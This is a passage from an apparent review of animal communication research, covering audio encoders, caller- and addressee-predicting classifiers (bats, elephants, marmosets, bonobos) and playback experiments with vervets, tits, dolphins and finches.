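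The amount of training data probably matters too, since people have recorded far more speech than animal sound. Comparing AVES-bio with the smaller version of HuBERT helps separate the effect of quantity from that of content, because the two models have essentially the same design. Sarkar and Magimai.-Doss (2025) report in *Comparing Self-Supervised Learning Models Pre-Trained on Human Speech and Animal Vocalizations* that HuBERT was trained on 960 hours of speech and AVES-bio on 360 hours of animal sounds. In the tests by Arias-Vergara and colleagues, AVES-bio scored higher in four of the seven settings and HuBERT in three, and the gap was always below 0.05. HuBERT's extra 600 hours may have made up for speech being less relevant, or neither difference may matter much at this scale.

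XEUS, the largest speech model, learned from over a million hours of speech in more than 4,000 languages, yet it did worse than the spectrum summary in four of the seven settings. In the tests by Cauzinille and colleagues, however, it was at least as good as the other speech models at identifying individual bats and dogs. A large amount of training speech therefore isn't enough by itself, but we can learn little about how much it helps from one model with such inconsistent results.

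### Calls above the models' range

Most of these encoders take in sound at 16,000 samples per second. A recording can represent frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, so everything above 8,000 hertz is lost. Sarkar and colleagues note that bat sonar can reach 200,000 hertz and marine mammal calls 150,000. The frequency bands of the disputed sperm whale vowels lie below 8,000 hertz, but many calls of other species extend above it. Dolph2Vec takes in 44,100 samples per second to keep more of the dolphins' whistles.

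One remedy is to slow the recording down. Fruit bat recordings made at 250,000 samples per second contain frequencies up to 125,000 hertz, and playing them about 15.6 times more slowly brings everything below 8,000 hertz. Another remedy is to cut the recording into 16 frequency bands, shift each one down, run the encoder on every band and combine the results. To shift a band, Sarkar and colleagues multiply it by a steady tone. Multiplying a 30,000-hertz sound by a 28,000-hertz tone produces sounds at the difference, 2,000 hertz, and the sum, 58,000 hertz. A filter then removes the higher one.

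With an encoder trained on general and animal sounds, accuracy at telling ten fruit bats apart was 64% from the lowest frequency band alone, 68% with the best way of combining bands, and 73% with slowed recordings. But slowing bird recordings reduced accuracy at naming species from 81% to 67%, perhaps because most of what identifies these birds was already in the encoder's frequency range and slowing distorted it.

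Cauzinille and colleagues got a different result for the same fruit bats. Lowering the pitch made their speech models less accurate, even when they used the original recordings with the high frequencies intact. The two teams used different encoders and methods, so it isn't clear which difference matters. A researcher studying a new ultrasonic species would have to try several approaches.

### What realistic sounds and good scores leave open

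A high score with a speech model shows that its embeddings preserve differences that matter for the task. It doesn't show that the signal resembles language, since speech models also score well on mosquito wingbeats. The HuBERT layers that work best for animal sounds tend to come before those that represent words, which also suggests that the scores don't depend on a resemblance to language.

Good scores don't show that a model understands the animals either. Mustun and colleagues warn that success at sorting dolphin whistles isn't evidence that a model has inferred what the whistles mean or do. NatureLM-audio can seem to understand more because it answers in English, but it learned those answers from labels and notes that people wrote. If recordists had labeled every harsh bark an alarm, including barks used in play, the model would have learned to do the same.

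Realistic generated sounds raise the same problem. In *Music of the Deep*, Sinha and Chavan (2026) used six encoders to compared 45 clips from WhAM with natural codas of similar length. With five of the encoders, the generated clips were measurably further from natural codas than natural codas were from one another. They then kept only the 12 clips that fell within the natural range on several other measurements, such as background noise and the spread of frequencies. These clips were still further away with all six encoders, but only one gap remained statistically significant after correcting for the six tests.

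This is a small sample, and a later version of WhAM may produce codas that no encoder can distinguish from real ones. That version would have captured the structure of codas very well, but it might still not represent when a whale would use them, just as people can copy a sentence in a script they can't read. Playing the codas to whales could test whether whales treat them as real, but even if they did, that wouldn't show that WhAM represents what the codas mean.

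Encoders can also make animal sounds seem more human than the evidence supports. Sinha and Chavan used human ratings of music and everyday sounds to find directions in the embeddings associated with pleasant or intense feelings. Whale codas varied along most of these directions about as widely as the human-rated sounds did. A varied set of engine noises might do the same, and the researchers stress that their result describes the sounds, not what whales feel.

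### The case for using them anyway

Model builders can reply that finding calls doesn't require knowing what they mean. Biologists keep finding sounds that no existing classifier covers. The Decoder cites the "biotwang", a strange underwater sound that researchers only recently linked to Bryde's whales. Once a model has turned an archive into embeddings, a biologist can label a few examples of a new sound, train a simple classifier and search years of recordings. That search would have taken months by ear, and the method works whether the model was trained on speech, birds or general audio.

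This is a strong argument, and the search also makes playback experiments easier, because researchers can find more examples of a call before deciding which to play. But the search can't find differences that the embeddings leave out. Suppose the squirrels' hawk and fox barks differed only in a faint overtone at 12,000 hertz. An encoder that registers nothing above 8,000 hertz would give both barks almost the same embedding, and the researcher could search ten summers of recordings without learning that there were two kinds.

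## What classifiers that predict caller, addressee and context show

An encoder may give the squirrels' hawk and fox barks different embeddings for reasons unrelated to hawks or foxes. To check, researchers label each call with its caller, addressee and context, then train a classifier to predict those labels from the sound. If the classifier does better than chance on calls left out of its training, something in the recordings correlates with the label. Biologists have used this method to argue that fruit bats sound different when they quarrel over food than over a sleeping place, and that elephants and marmosets address one another with something like names.

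### Comparing accuracy with chance

Suppose the squirrel researcher labels 200 barks by caller, trains a classifier on 150 of them, and finds that it identifies the right squirrel for 60% of the other 50. If five squirrels bark equally often, guessing would be right 20% of the time, so 60% is a good result. But if one squirrel made 60% of the barks, the classifier could get the same score by predicting that squirrel every time.

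She can avoid this problem by using balanced accuracy (also called unweighted average recall). She can also run a permutation test, in which she shuffles the labels among the barks, trains a new classifier and repeats this many times. Shuffling removes any link between squirrel and sound, but the new classifiers can still use the fact that one squirrel barks more than the others. If only 1% of them do as well as the original, chance is an unlikely explanation.

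It is also hard to compare accuracies across tasks, since 62% is less impressive with two possible answers than with seven. A simple adjustment is

(accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

### What fruit bats quarrel about

For *Everyday bat vocalizations contain information about emitter, addressee, context, and behavior* (2016), Yossi Yovel's group recorded 22 Egyptian fruit bats around the clock for 75 days. They collected 162,376 vocalisations, nearly all from quarrels between two bats. Trained students identified the callers by watching the videos for mouth movements, and excluded any call when they were unsure which bat had made it. The analysis used 14,863 calls by seven adult females.

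People can't easily tell these quarrels apart by ear. The researchers sorted most of them into four situations: squabbles over food, confrontations between bats perched close together, squabbles in the daytime sleeping cluster, and females' protests against mating attempts. Their classifier cut each call into overlapping 20-millisecond slices and described the mix of frequencies in each slice with 64 numbers. It did not use the order or timing of the slices.

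| Predicted from the call | Balanced accuracy | Chance | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller, out of 7 | 71% | 14% | 0.66 |
| Caller, out of 15 (with bats from an earlier experiment) | 56% | 7% | 0.53 |
| Situation, out of 4 | 61% | 25% | 0.48 |
| Addressee's sex | 64% | 50% | 0.28 |
| Addressee, out of 3 (for the caller with the most data) | 50% | 33% | 0.25 |
| Whether the bats part or stay together | 62% | 50% | 0.24 |
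| Which bat stays and which leaves, out of 4 outcomes | 41% | 25% | 0.21 |

The calls therefore carry a good deal of information about the caller and the situation, and a little about the addressee and the outcome.

The researchers ruled out several simpler explanations. A full mouth might change how a bat sounds, so they repeated the test using only food quarrels in which the caller's mouth was empty, and accuracy was 64%. They could not predict the situation from the background noise between syllables. If one bat did most of the quarrelling in the sleeping cluster, a classifier could guess the situation by recognising her voice, so they also tested each caller separately, and accuracy rose to 75% on average. For the addressee, they tested single callers in single situations, and the classifier beat chance in 12 of 14 cases.

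One remaining weakness is that they tested each call on a classifier trained on all the others, which could include calls from the same night or even the same squabble. If a bat was unusually agitated one evening, her calls from that evening would resemble one another whatever they were about. Checking the background noise doesn't rule this out, because the resemblance would be in her voice. Nor does the permutation test, because shuffling the labels call by call also removes any link between label and evening. The scores for caller and situation are high enough that they would probably hold up under a stricter test, but those for addressee and outcome might not.

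### How a classifier can be right for the wrong reason

Machine-learning researchers call this problem leakage. The training data contain information about the test data that wouldn't be available in real use, such as the background noise on a particular day. If the squirrel researcher recorded one squirrel on a windy Monday and another on a calm Tuesday, a classifier could tell the squirrels apart perfectly by the sound of the wind.

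The encoder comparison by Arias-Vergara and colleagues suggests how much leakage can matter. They wanted calls from every zebra finch in each of three parts of their data, but 13 of the 33 birds had fewer than three recording sessions. For those 13, they cut the largest session into blocks, so some training and test calls came from the same session. For the other 20, they kept each session within one part. The best encoder's recall at identifying the caller was 0.58 overall, but 0.81 for the 13 birds and 0.44 for the other 20.

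The gap doesn't measure leakage exactly, because the two groups contain different birds. The little owls are a better comparison because the researchers tested the same 16 birds across two separate sets of recordings. Scores fell by 0.19 to 0.37, depending on the encoder, although less training data may explain part of the fall. Scores for rock hyraxes hardly changed. Finches seem to have individual voices, since 0.44 is far above the 0.03 expected from guessing, but splitting every session between training and test data would have greatly overestimated how well a machine can recognise them.

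The usual remedy is to hold out whole days or sessions. To test caller identity, *Female African elephant rumbles differ between populations and sympatric social groups* held out all of a caller's rumbles from one randomly chosen date, because rumbles from the same day may share the caller's mood, the situation and the weather. Researchers can also alter the recordings to reduce the influence of recording conditions, and *Automatic acoustic identification of individual animals* (Stowell, Petrusková and colleagues, 2018) introduced ways to do this that work with any classifier.

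Holding out sessions doesn't help if the misleading difference recurs in every session. Suppose squirrels always bark at hawks from the top of a mound and at foxes from inside a burrow entrance. The burrow muffles the fox barks, so a classifier could identify the predator in any session even if the squirrels gave the same bark for both. The researcher would have to compare hawk and fox barks from the same place.

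Arousal is harder to deal with. A frightened animal may call louder, higher and more harshly, and some situations or companions may frighten it more than others. The bat researchers accept that emotion might explain their results, but point out that a listener could still learn something from the emotion in a call. That is enough to defend the claim that calls carry information, but not the claim that a call names the listener, because a bat may be tenser around one neighbour than another without having a name for either.

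### Elephant "names"

Pardo, Fristrup and colleagues (2024), in *African elephants address one another with individually specific name-like calls*, analysed 469 low rumbles that 101 wild elephants in Kenya made to 117 receivers. The callers were adult females and young elephants. They called to contact a relative out of sight, to greet one, or while tending a calf. The researchers identified the receiver from behaviour. For example, if only one elephant answered a contact call, they took that elephant to be the receiver. They excluded calls with several possible receivers.

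The elephant researchers used a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each sort calls by a series of questions about the sound and then vote on the answer. It identified the right receiver for 27.5% of calls. One of the 117 elephants received 40 of the 469 calls, so always naming that elephant would be right about 8.5% of the time, whereas chance would be below 1% if all receivers were equally likely. Forests given randomly shuffled sounds averaged 8.0%, which is the right baseline. The adjusted score is about 0.21, close to the bats' lowest.

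A random forest could also often predict the receiver by recognising the caller's voice, because half of the callers had at most two receivers in the data. To control for this, the researchers compared calls by the same elephant. Calls to the same receiver were more alike than calls to different receivers, even after allowing for the date, the situation and the type of relationship, such as mother and calf. The effect was modest, explaining about 6% of the variation in similarity that the other factors did not.

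Dolphins address one another by copying the other dolphin's signature whistle, so the researchers checked whether elephants also imitate the receiver. The random forest identified the receiver more accurately than its baseline both for calls that sounded more like the receiver than was usual for that caller (20.1% against 7.7%) and for calls that sounded less like the receiver (32.6% against 17.9%). Elephants therefore don't seem to need imitation to address one another.

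The evidence that different elephants use the same name for an individual was much weaker. When the random forest had to identify a receiver from callers whose calls to that elephant weren't in its training data, it was right 1.1% of the time, compared with 1.4% for shuffled data. Michael Pardo suggests that callers may use related nicknames, as people might call the same woman Liz, Elizabeth or Ellie (Neme, 2024, *Elephants may call each other by name, a rare trait in nature*). Calls by different elephants to the same receiver were slightly more alike than calls to different receivers, which fits this idea, but the effect accounted for only 0.4% of the variation.

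The 1.1% is also weak evidence against shared names. At least half of the receivers had only one known caller, so holding out that caller's calls left the random forest with no training examples for that receiver. It was bound to get those calls wrong, whether or not elephants share names.

The researchers then played rumbles to 17 elephants from a loudspeaker about 50 metres away. Most heard two calls by the same relative at least a week apart, one originally addressed to them and one addressed to another elephant. The researchers varied the order between elephants, and the people who scored the responses didn't know which call was which. Elephants approached the speaker sooner, called sooner and called about 2.4 times as often after hearing a call addressed to them. One elephant approached and called eight times after the call addressed to her, but stayed away and called only once after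 the other. The time elephants spent on alert didn't differ clearly between the two calls.

Most recordings were played both to the elephant they were addressed to and to another elephant as a comparison, so a rumble that was simply louder or more urgent would have excited both. The experiment also compared calls made by the same elephant. Together, these comparisons are good evidence that rumbles contain something specific to the receiver and that receivers respond to it.

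Critics doubt that this is a name. Yovel told Neme that fewer than 500 calls is very few for such a study, and that more than one caller has to use a sound for it to be a name. If someone always greeted one friend with "hi hi hi" and another with "hey hey hey", he said, an algorithm would probably treat the greetings as names. The playback doesn't rule this out, because a friend used to hearing "hi hi hi" might well look up at it and ignore "hey hey hey".

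Kurt Hammerschmidt, who studies vocal communication at the German primate research centre in Göttingen, rejects the conclusion altogether. He argues that names should form clearly separate categories, and that a good classification should be at least four to ten times better than chance. The elephants' 27.5% is only 3.4 times the baseline. A multiple of chance is a poor general standard, since even a perfect classifier can only be twice as good as chance when there are two equally likely answers. But he also cites a study of female coo calls that identified the caller out of 67 with 68.5% accuracy. That gives an adjusted score of 0.68, so the comparison still weakens the elephant result when we use the adjusted score.

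He also says that only three of the 17 elephants vocalised more after their own call, and finds the statistical significance puzzling. The differences in how soon elephants approached and called don't depend on that count, but the sample is so small that a larger experiment could easily change the estimates. Pardo's team doesn't know which part of a rumble contains the supposed name, according to The Conversation's *African elephants address one another with name-like calls*. If the researchers could isolate it, they could test whether several callers use it, and whether elephants ever use it for an elephant that isn't there.

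### Marmoset "names"

Later in 2024, Oren, Shapira and colleagues made a similar claim in *Vocal labeling of others by nonhuman primates*, using far more calls from far fewer animals. They studied ten captive marmosets, small monkeys that live in family groups. They put two in a room at a time, let them see each other, then placed a barrier between them. Marmosets that can't see each other take turns giving long, high "phee" calls, and the team recorded 53,993 of these. They assumed that every call was meant for the other monkey.

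Separate random forests were trained for each caller, so the caller's voice couldn't reveal the receiver. The measure of success was the area under the curve, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score for, say, "addressed to Ella" to a call addressed to Ella than to one that wasn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The average was 0.80, and the highest was 0.94, for calls made by Adonis.

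Each session had only one pair of monkeys, so a classifier could have learned to recognise sessions instead of receivers. Oren and colleagues trained new classifiers with a whole session left out and tested them on that session. Accuracy did not differ significantly from before, so leakage is a much less likely explanation here than in the bat study.

It doesn't rule out that a marmoset's mood differs consistently depending on which monkey it meets. The pairs included relatives and members of different families, and a marmoset may always be calmer when its mate is behind the barrier than when a stranger is.

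Unlike the elephants, the marmosets showed fairly consistent signs of sharing labels. Family members' calls to the same receiver resembled each other more than they resembled the family's calls to other receivers or other families' calls to that receiver. In two of the three families, the adults were unrelated and had met when mature, so the researchers concluded that marmosets learn the labels from one another. They found no sign that callers were copying the receiver's own calls. Shared attitudes could also explain some of the similarity, for example if both members of a pair are wary of the same outsider. A stricter test would be to train a classifier on calls from some members of a family and check whether it can identify the receivers of another member's calls.

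In the playback experiment, a computer took the place of one monkey and answered the other's calls with recordings. All three marmosets tested were more likely to answer calls that had originally been addressed to them. At any given moment after such a call, they were about four times as likely to reply as after a call addressed to another monkey.

The researchers also tested whether the marmosets addressed their replies to the monkey that had called. If a monkey heard a call from Bareket, its own classifier should label its reply "addressed to Bareket". Two monkeys, Adonis and Baloo, replied this way more often than chance. The third, Bolt, did not, and tended to answer calls from Baloo and Bareket with calls that the classifier labelled as addressed to Bhumi, the dominant female. The researchers suggest that monkeys follow different strategies when they reply, but the classifier may also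 have mislabelled Bolt's calls.

This part of the experiment is unusually informative because it connects what a monkey hears with the calls it then makes. But the evidence is limited to three animals and one failure. In earlier sessions, each monkey had also heard the calls addressed to it, so familiarity might explain some of the extra replies.

In 2025, Jaakkola raised several concerns about the findings. Oren and Omer (2025) replied that the labels are arbitrary and socially learned, and that classifiers trained across callers reveal conventions specific to each family. The dispute depends partly on what counts as a name. *Name use by companion parrots* (2026) notes that people in a group use a proper name in similar ways and can use it to refer to someone who is absent. It concludes that, by that standard, nobody has found unequivocal name use in wild animals. The elephant and marmoset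 experiments tested only calls to a listener taking part in the exchange.

### Combinations of bonobo calls

Researchers can also work in the opposite direction, using the circumstances of a call to estimate what it means. Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025) did this in *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos* to find out whether bonobos combine calls as people combine words. A combination is compositional if its meaning depends on the meanings of its parts. Berthet (2025) illustrated two kinds in a talk, *Bonobo vocal communication and the evolution of compositionality*. She calls a combination trivial if the meanings of its parts add up, as in "blond dancer", which describes someone who is blond and is a dancer. "Bad dancer" is nontrivial because "bad" modifies "dancer", so the phrase describes someone who dances badly, not a bad person who also dances.

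The bonobo team recorded 735 instances of calling by 30 wild bonobos and noted which of 336 features were present each time. The features included what the caller was doing, what it did next, what was happening nearby and how the visible audience behaved afterwards. Of the 735 instances, 170 were combinations, which the team defined as two calls within two seconds of each other. The recordings included seven single call types and 19 types of combination.

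The researchers used a statistical technique called multiple correspondence analysis to place every instance on a map, with calls given in similar circumstances close together. They used the average position of each call type to represent its meaning. If the positions of a combination's two parts didn't predict where the combination lay, they counted it as a sign of nontrivial compositionality. For example, they interpreted one hoot as "pay attention to me", another as "I am excited", and the two together as "pay attention to me, I am in distress".

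They reported several compositional structures, and all seven common call types appeared in at least one combination. Mélissa Berthet was cautious about the translations. She said in Scientific American's *Bonobos’ Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language* that the results looked like nontrivial compositionality "at least in the mathematical sense", but that the team wasn't yet sure what it meant.

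In The New York Times (2025), a researcher named Bolhuis objects that compositionality also requires rules of syntax for building phrases and larger units. Simon Townsend, a member of the bonobo team, replied that pairing calls might have been a first step towards syntax. Shane Steinert-Threlkeld, a computational linguist, wanted to see whether more sophisticated analysis would support the results.

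Wartel, Lind and colleagues (August 2026) reported in *Structure without semantics* that they did not. The team replaced every feature with a coin toss, so that no call type had any connection with any circumstance, and ran the original analysis on 10,000 such datasets. It produced at least one significant result in 34.5% of them, and in 84.3% when the team also kept the gaps where the original data were missing. They say the rate should have been about 5%.

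These rates show that a significant comparison from this procedure is weak evidence. Part of the reason is that the distances on the map aren't independent. An error in the position of A, for example, affects its distances to both B and C. Some positions were also based on very few calls. Each combination had 5 to 18 examples, from 3 to 12 bonobos. The rates don't show that random data would often reproduce the whole bonobo result, because a dataset needed only one significant comparison to count, whereas Berthet and colleagues reported several structures.

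Wartel and colleagues then ran a permutation test on the real data. They gave each call type equal weight, shuffled the call labels 10,000 times, redrew the map each time and measured how far apart the call types were. In about 26% of runs, the types were at least as far apart with shuffled labels as with the real ones (p = 0.26). They ignored which bonobo was calling when they shuffled the labels, but this is unlikely to have hidden a real effect, because if individual bonobos favoured certain calls and certain situations, ignoring the caller would tend to make the real labels look better.

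Wartel and colleagues conclude that the original study provides no statistically significant evidence of compositionality. That conclusion is reasonable for these data, but it doesn't show that bonobos lack compositionality. They test whether the 26 call types differ overall across 336 features, many of which may have nothing to do with meaning. With so many features, the test could easily miss a real difference in two or three combinations. A study with more examples of fewer combinations, and with features chosen in advance, would have a better chance of finding it.

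### Information that animals may not use

The bat researchers define information as "potential knowledge", meaning what a listener could in principle extract from the sound. A classifier measures information in this sense. Eight years later, Pardo and colleagues noted that nobody yet knew whether the bats perceive the information about the addressee.

Bats might not hear the differences the classifier found, since it compared 64 measurements per slice and learned from thousands of labelled examples. They might also hear the differences but ignore them because they don't need them. In most of these quarrels the two bats are within 10 centimetres of each other, so the one being shouted at already knows who is shouting, at whom and about what. A bystander in a dark cave would have more to gain, but only if the subject of the quarrel mattered to it.

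Predicting the outcome from a call doesn't show that the listener reacts to the call. A very angry bat may call more harshly and also be more likely to chase its neighbour away. The call would then predict the neighbour's departure even if the neighbour were deaf. The bonobo data have the same limitation. They include what the audience did after each call, but the audience could see the same events as the caller.

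Animals may also use information that a classifier misses. The bat classifier didn't use timing, which may well matter to bats. The calls may therefore contain more information than its accuracy suggests, and even if it had failed to predict the addressee, bats might still be able to tell who a call was addressed to.

To test whether listeners use the information a classifier finds, researchers have to change that information while keeping everything else the same, and see whether listeners respond differently. The elephant experiment came close by using two calls from the same caller. For the bats, a researcher could play a bystander two protests by the same female, matched for loudness and harshness, one from a quarrel over food and one from the sleeping cluster. If the bat went to look for food after the food protest but not the other, with no quarrel going on nearby, it would be using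 the difference that the classifier found.

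## What playback experiments establish

When a bat flies toward a quarrel over food, we can't tell whether the calls or the smell of the food attracted it. Researchers can remove the smell by playing the calls through a loudspeaker in a quiet cave with no food. They also choose which call to play and when. If bats respond differently to two calls, and nothing else differs between the trials, the difference between the calls must be the cause.

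Playback experiments are almost as old as sound recording. According to *Bioacoustic Field Research*, Richard Garner used a phonograph in 1890 to record monkeys in zoos in Washington and New York and play the calls back to others of their species. Later biologists forgot this work, and the best-known playback experiment dates from 1980.

### Vervet monkeys and their predators

Biologists had known since the 1960s that vervets give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. But a monkey that ran up a tree after a leopard alarm might have seen the leopard itself or followed its neighbours. So in *Monkey Responses to Three Different Alarm Calls*, Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler (1980) played recorded alarms to wild vervets in Kenya when no predator was around. They hid a loudspeaker nearby and filmed the monkeys for ten seconds before each call and ten seconds after. The table shows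 the results for monkeys on the ground. Each number is a count of trials in which at least one monkey showed more of a given behaviour after the call than before it.

| Alarm played | Trials | Ran into a tree | Ran into cover | Looked up | Looked down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 19 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Eagle | 14 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Snake | 19 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 |

The most common responses suit the predators, since a tree is a good refuge from a leopard and a python is likely to be in the grass. But these responses are only tendencies. In 11 of the 19 leopard trials, no monkey ran into a tree. When the monkeys were already in trees, eagle alarms made at least one look up in 11 of 17 trials and at least one look down in 12.

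Many biologists then thought that alarm calls expressed only how frightened the caller was. If so, the length and loudness of a call should have mattered more than its type. The researchers made short alarms, averaging 0.3 seconds, and long ones, averaging 3.7 seconds. They also ran trials with all three types at about the same loudness. The monkeys still responded differently to the three types, so the differences in sound between the types must have mattered.

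Later work has raised doubts about what the calls mean. In *Vervets revisited*, Price, Wadewitz and colleagues (2015) found that a statistical classifier matched 98.7% of females' alarm calls to the right kind of predator. When they added similar-sounding calls from fights between monkeys, accuracy fell to 71.4%, partly because the classifier now had five possible answers instead of three. But calls much like the eagle and snake alarms also occurred in fights, and only the females' leopard call remained clearly distinct from the other calls. "Eagle" may therefore be too narrow a translation, even though monkeys that hear the call often look up.

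If vervets use similar calls for predators and fights, listeners need some other way to tell which is happening. In *Context-dependent alarm responses in wild vervet monkeys*, Deshpande, van de Waal and Zuberbühler (2023) tested whether listeners use context. They worked in South Africa, where males bark both at predators on the ground and in clashes with neighbouring groups. Eight females each heard the same recorded bark twice, once in a quiet period and once during a clash they were not involved in. They looked towards the loudspeaker and scanned their surroundings for less time during the clash.

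The researchers infer that the females took the bark to be part of the fighting. That is plausible, but the noise of the clash might also have distracted them from the bark. The researchers report that half of the females startled in the quiet period and none during the clash, a difference they count as significant (p = 0.04). However, only four females responded differently in the two conditions, and an exact test gives p = 0.125. No female ran for a tree, as the Kenyan vervets famously did, in any of the 16 trials, including those in the quiet period.

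A suitable response to a call isn't evidence that the call works like a word, as an experiment with a drone shows. In *Nonhuman Primate Alarm Calls Then and Now*, Fischer (2020) describes how her team flew a drone over green monkeys, West African relatives of the vervets, and the monkeys gave calls very similar to the vervets' eagle alarms. When the team played only the sound of the drone on later days, the monkeys scanned the sky. A drone's hum isn't a signal, yet the monkeys had learned within days to treat it as a sign of something overhead. They may treat one another's alarms in the same way.

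Vervets may also be unusual. Snowdon, reviewing forty years of research that the vervet study inspired, notes that biologists have found clear evidence of predator-specific alarms in only a few other species.

### Making the comparison fair

Suppose the squirrel researcher plays one recording of three barks and one recording of two barks to 40 squirrels. Nearly all of them look up at the first and scan the ground at the second. She has tested 40 squirrels but only one recording of each kind, and the squirrels might be looking up because of a faint wingbeat in the first recording that she hasn't noticed. If she treats 40 tests of one recording as tests of 40 recordings, she is making a mistake that biologists call pseudoreplication.

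The researcher needs more recordings rather than more squirrels, because additional squirrels would all hear the same wingbeat. If the number of barks made no difference, either recording in a pair would be equally likely to make squirrels look up more. The chance that they would look up more for three barks in all of six separate pairs would then be 1 in 64.

Using a single recording weakens some conclusions more than others. Deshpande's team had only one good enough recording of each kind of bark, both from the same male. Each female heard the same recording in both settings, so an oddity in the recording can't explain why the setting mattered. The team also found no difference between responses to barks recorded near predators and barks recorded in clashes, but with only one recording of each, that result is weak evidence about whether vervets can tell such barks apart.

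*Sex roles in nest keeping* defends using begging calls from a single brood of blue tits by arguing that parents can't recognise a brood by its begging. This answers the concern about the chicks' identity, but the brood might still have been unusually hungry when the researchers recorded it.

Researchers can also build the sounds themselves. *Rapid song divergence leads to discordance between genetic distance and phenotypic characters* used artificial birdsongs with the average pitch and pace of 21 recordings from one subspecies and 10 from another. This removes background noise and the quirks of individual singers, but the birds still hear only one version of each song, which may have its own quirks. *Discrimination of Acoustic Stimuli and Maintenance of Graded Alarm Call Structure* avoids this by assembling a new sequence of meerkat alarms for every trial from randomly chosen calls and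 pauses.

A good experiment also needs a control sound that matches the test sound in everything except the feature under study. Otherwise, animals may respond to the sound's loudness or novelty. *Dolphins use whistles to communicate in what scientists believe is specialized language* reports that loud playbacks drove away wild dolphins in Sarasota Bay, and that the dolphins were less likely to flee once the team lowered the volume to a natural level.

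The people who score the responses should not know which sound the animal heard, because their expectations could bias the scores. For the vervet barks, a second person who didn't know the hypothesis scored half the videos. His measurements correlated fairly well with the first observer's, at 0.78 for looking towards the loudspeaker and 0.88 for vigilance.

Some experiments test whether animals treat two sounds as the same. In a habituation test, the researcher plays one sound repeatedly until the animal stops responding, and then plays another. If the animal responds again, it has noticed a difference. If it doesn't, it may be treating the two sounds as the same, or it may have stopped responding to playback altogether. A response to a third sound that clearly differs from both can rule out the second explanation.

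Some playback experiments compare calls that sound different but occur in similar situations. Price and colleagues cite experiments in which vervets that had got used to one call from fights between groups also responded less to another. Rhesus monkeys likewise did not distinguish between two calls that both go with favourite foods. The monkeys could presumably hear the difference in each case, which suggests they were attending to what the calls usually go with. Such a test can show that two calls are nearly interchangeable to a listener, but not what either one means.

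### Testing one meaning against another

Japanese tits give ABC calls to warn of predators and D calls to attract other tits. They combine the two as ABC–D when they recruit others to mob a predator that is sitting still. *Call combinations in birds and the evolution of compositional syntax* explains that listeners turn their heads from side to side after ABC, approach the caller after D, and do both at once after ABC–D.

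If the combination is just two separate messages, one after the other, the order of the calls should make little difference. In *Experimental evidence for compositional syntax in bird calls*, the biologist Toshitaka Suzuki and colleagues tested this by playing the calls in reverse, as D–ABC. The tits scanned less and rarely approached the loudspeaker, so order does matter to them.

Another possibility is that tits learn ABC–D as a single long call, much as people learn "goodbye" without thinking about its parts. D–ABC would then fail because it is unfamiliar. Suzuki's team therefore replaced D with "tää", the recruitment call of the willow tit, a species that joins the same flocks. Japanese tits responded to this new combination much as they do to ABC–D, which suggests they combine the meanings of the two parts.

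*Compositionality in human and animal communication* points out that this argument assumes Japanese tits have learned what "tää" means. European great tits respond to the mobbing calls of a related species that lives elsewhere, so they don't need experience with those calls to understand them. If the same is true of Japanese tits and "tää", perhaps because it resembles their own D call, they might hear the new combination as a slightly odd ABC–D.

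In a later experiment described by Salis and colleagues, tits did not respond when ABC and D came from two different places. This is further evidence that tits don't treat the two calls as independent messages. It doesn't rule out a single memorised call, because that would also have to come from one bird. The evidence that order matters is therefore stronger than the evidence that tits apply a general rule, especially as these experiments concern only one natural combination. *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* describes a continuing dispute over whether that combination counts as syntax.

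The main question about dolphins has been whether their signature whistles work like names. In 2013, Stephanie King and Vincent Janik played copies of signature whistles to wild bottlenose dolphins. The dolphins called back when they heard a copy of their own whistle, but not when they heard another dolphin's. The Scientist reported this as evidence that dolphins use and respond to individual names.

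In some earlier playbacks, dolphins turned more often towards the whistles of animals they knew well. *Recognition of Frequency Modulated Whistle-Like Sounds by a Bottlenose Dolphin* offers a simpler explanation, that they may have been distinguishing familiar sounds from unfamiliar ones without knowing whose whistles they were. This fits King and Janik's result less well, because dolphins also know the whistles of others in their population, although a dolphin probably knows its own whistle best.

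A dolphin's reply to a played-back call doesn't show whether it took the call as a greeting or a challenge. King, Sayigh and colleagues (2013) note in *Vocal copying of individually distinctive signature whistles in bottlenose dolphins* that birds often copy a rival's song when they are being aggressive, whereas other animals use learned signals to address one another in a friendly way. To tell which it is, researchers have to see what the animals do next.

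Laela Sayigh's team in Sarasota Bay can often do that from its drone footage. The team knows the signature whistles of most of the roughly 170 dolphins there. In *First evidence for widespread sharing of stereotyped non-signature whistle types*, Sayigh, Jensen and colleagues (2025) report 22 shared non-signature types.

The discovery changed the purpose of the team's playbacks. In WLRN (2026), Sayigh says the experiments first tested whether dolphins recognise one another by voice, apart from the pattern of the whistle. Dolphins don't appear to do this. The team now plays the shared whistles, and one type often makes dolphins swim away, so Sayigh suggests that it may be an alarm.

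In a 2024 version of the study, Sayigh, Janik and colleagues propose that another type, NSWB, is a "query" that dolphins make when they hear something unexpected. In two trials, the dolphin that heard the playback produced NSWB itself. If the idea is right, the researchers expect males to be more interested than females with calves in exploring an unfamiliar sound.

This prediction is useful because a test could show that it is wrong. The "alarm" interpretation needs a similar test, since dolphins might also leave because a whistle means "let's go" or because they dislike the caller. The team could check whether the dolphins bunch together or search for a shark before leaving. Sayigh is rightly cautious and told National Geographic that the whistles "could function like words".

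### Asking finches to sort their calls

To test whether zebra finches divide up their calls as people do, Julie Elie and colleagues trained the birds to press buttons for seeds. Elie had spent years recording finches and noting what they were doing, and had sorted their vocalisations into 11 types. In the experiment, published in 2025, the birds heard calls in random order from a collection of about 8,000, made by more than 30 finches. They could skip any call that wasn't of the rewarded type.

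The large collection guards against pseudoreplication because a bird couldn't succeed by memorising one recording or one caller's voice. The finches distinguished all 11 types well, but they sometimes confused the soft "tet" they give when close together with the loud distance call they give when they can't see each other. Although these two calls sound very different, both help birds keep in contact. The finches seldom confused "tet" with "thuk", an alarm call that sounds much more like it. Scientific American reports that they also mixed up calls of aggression and distress.

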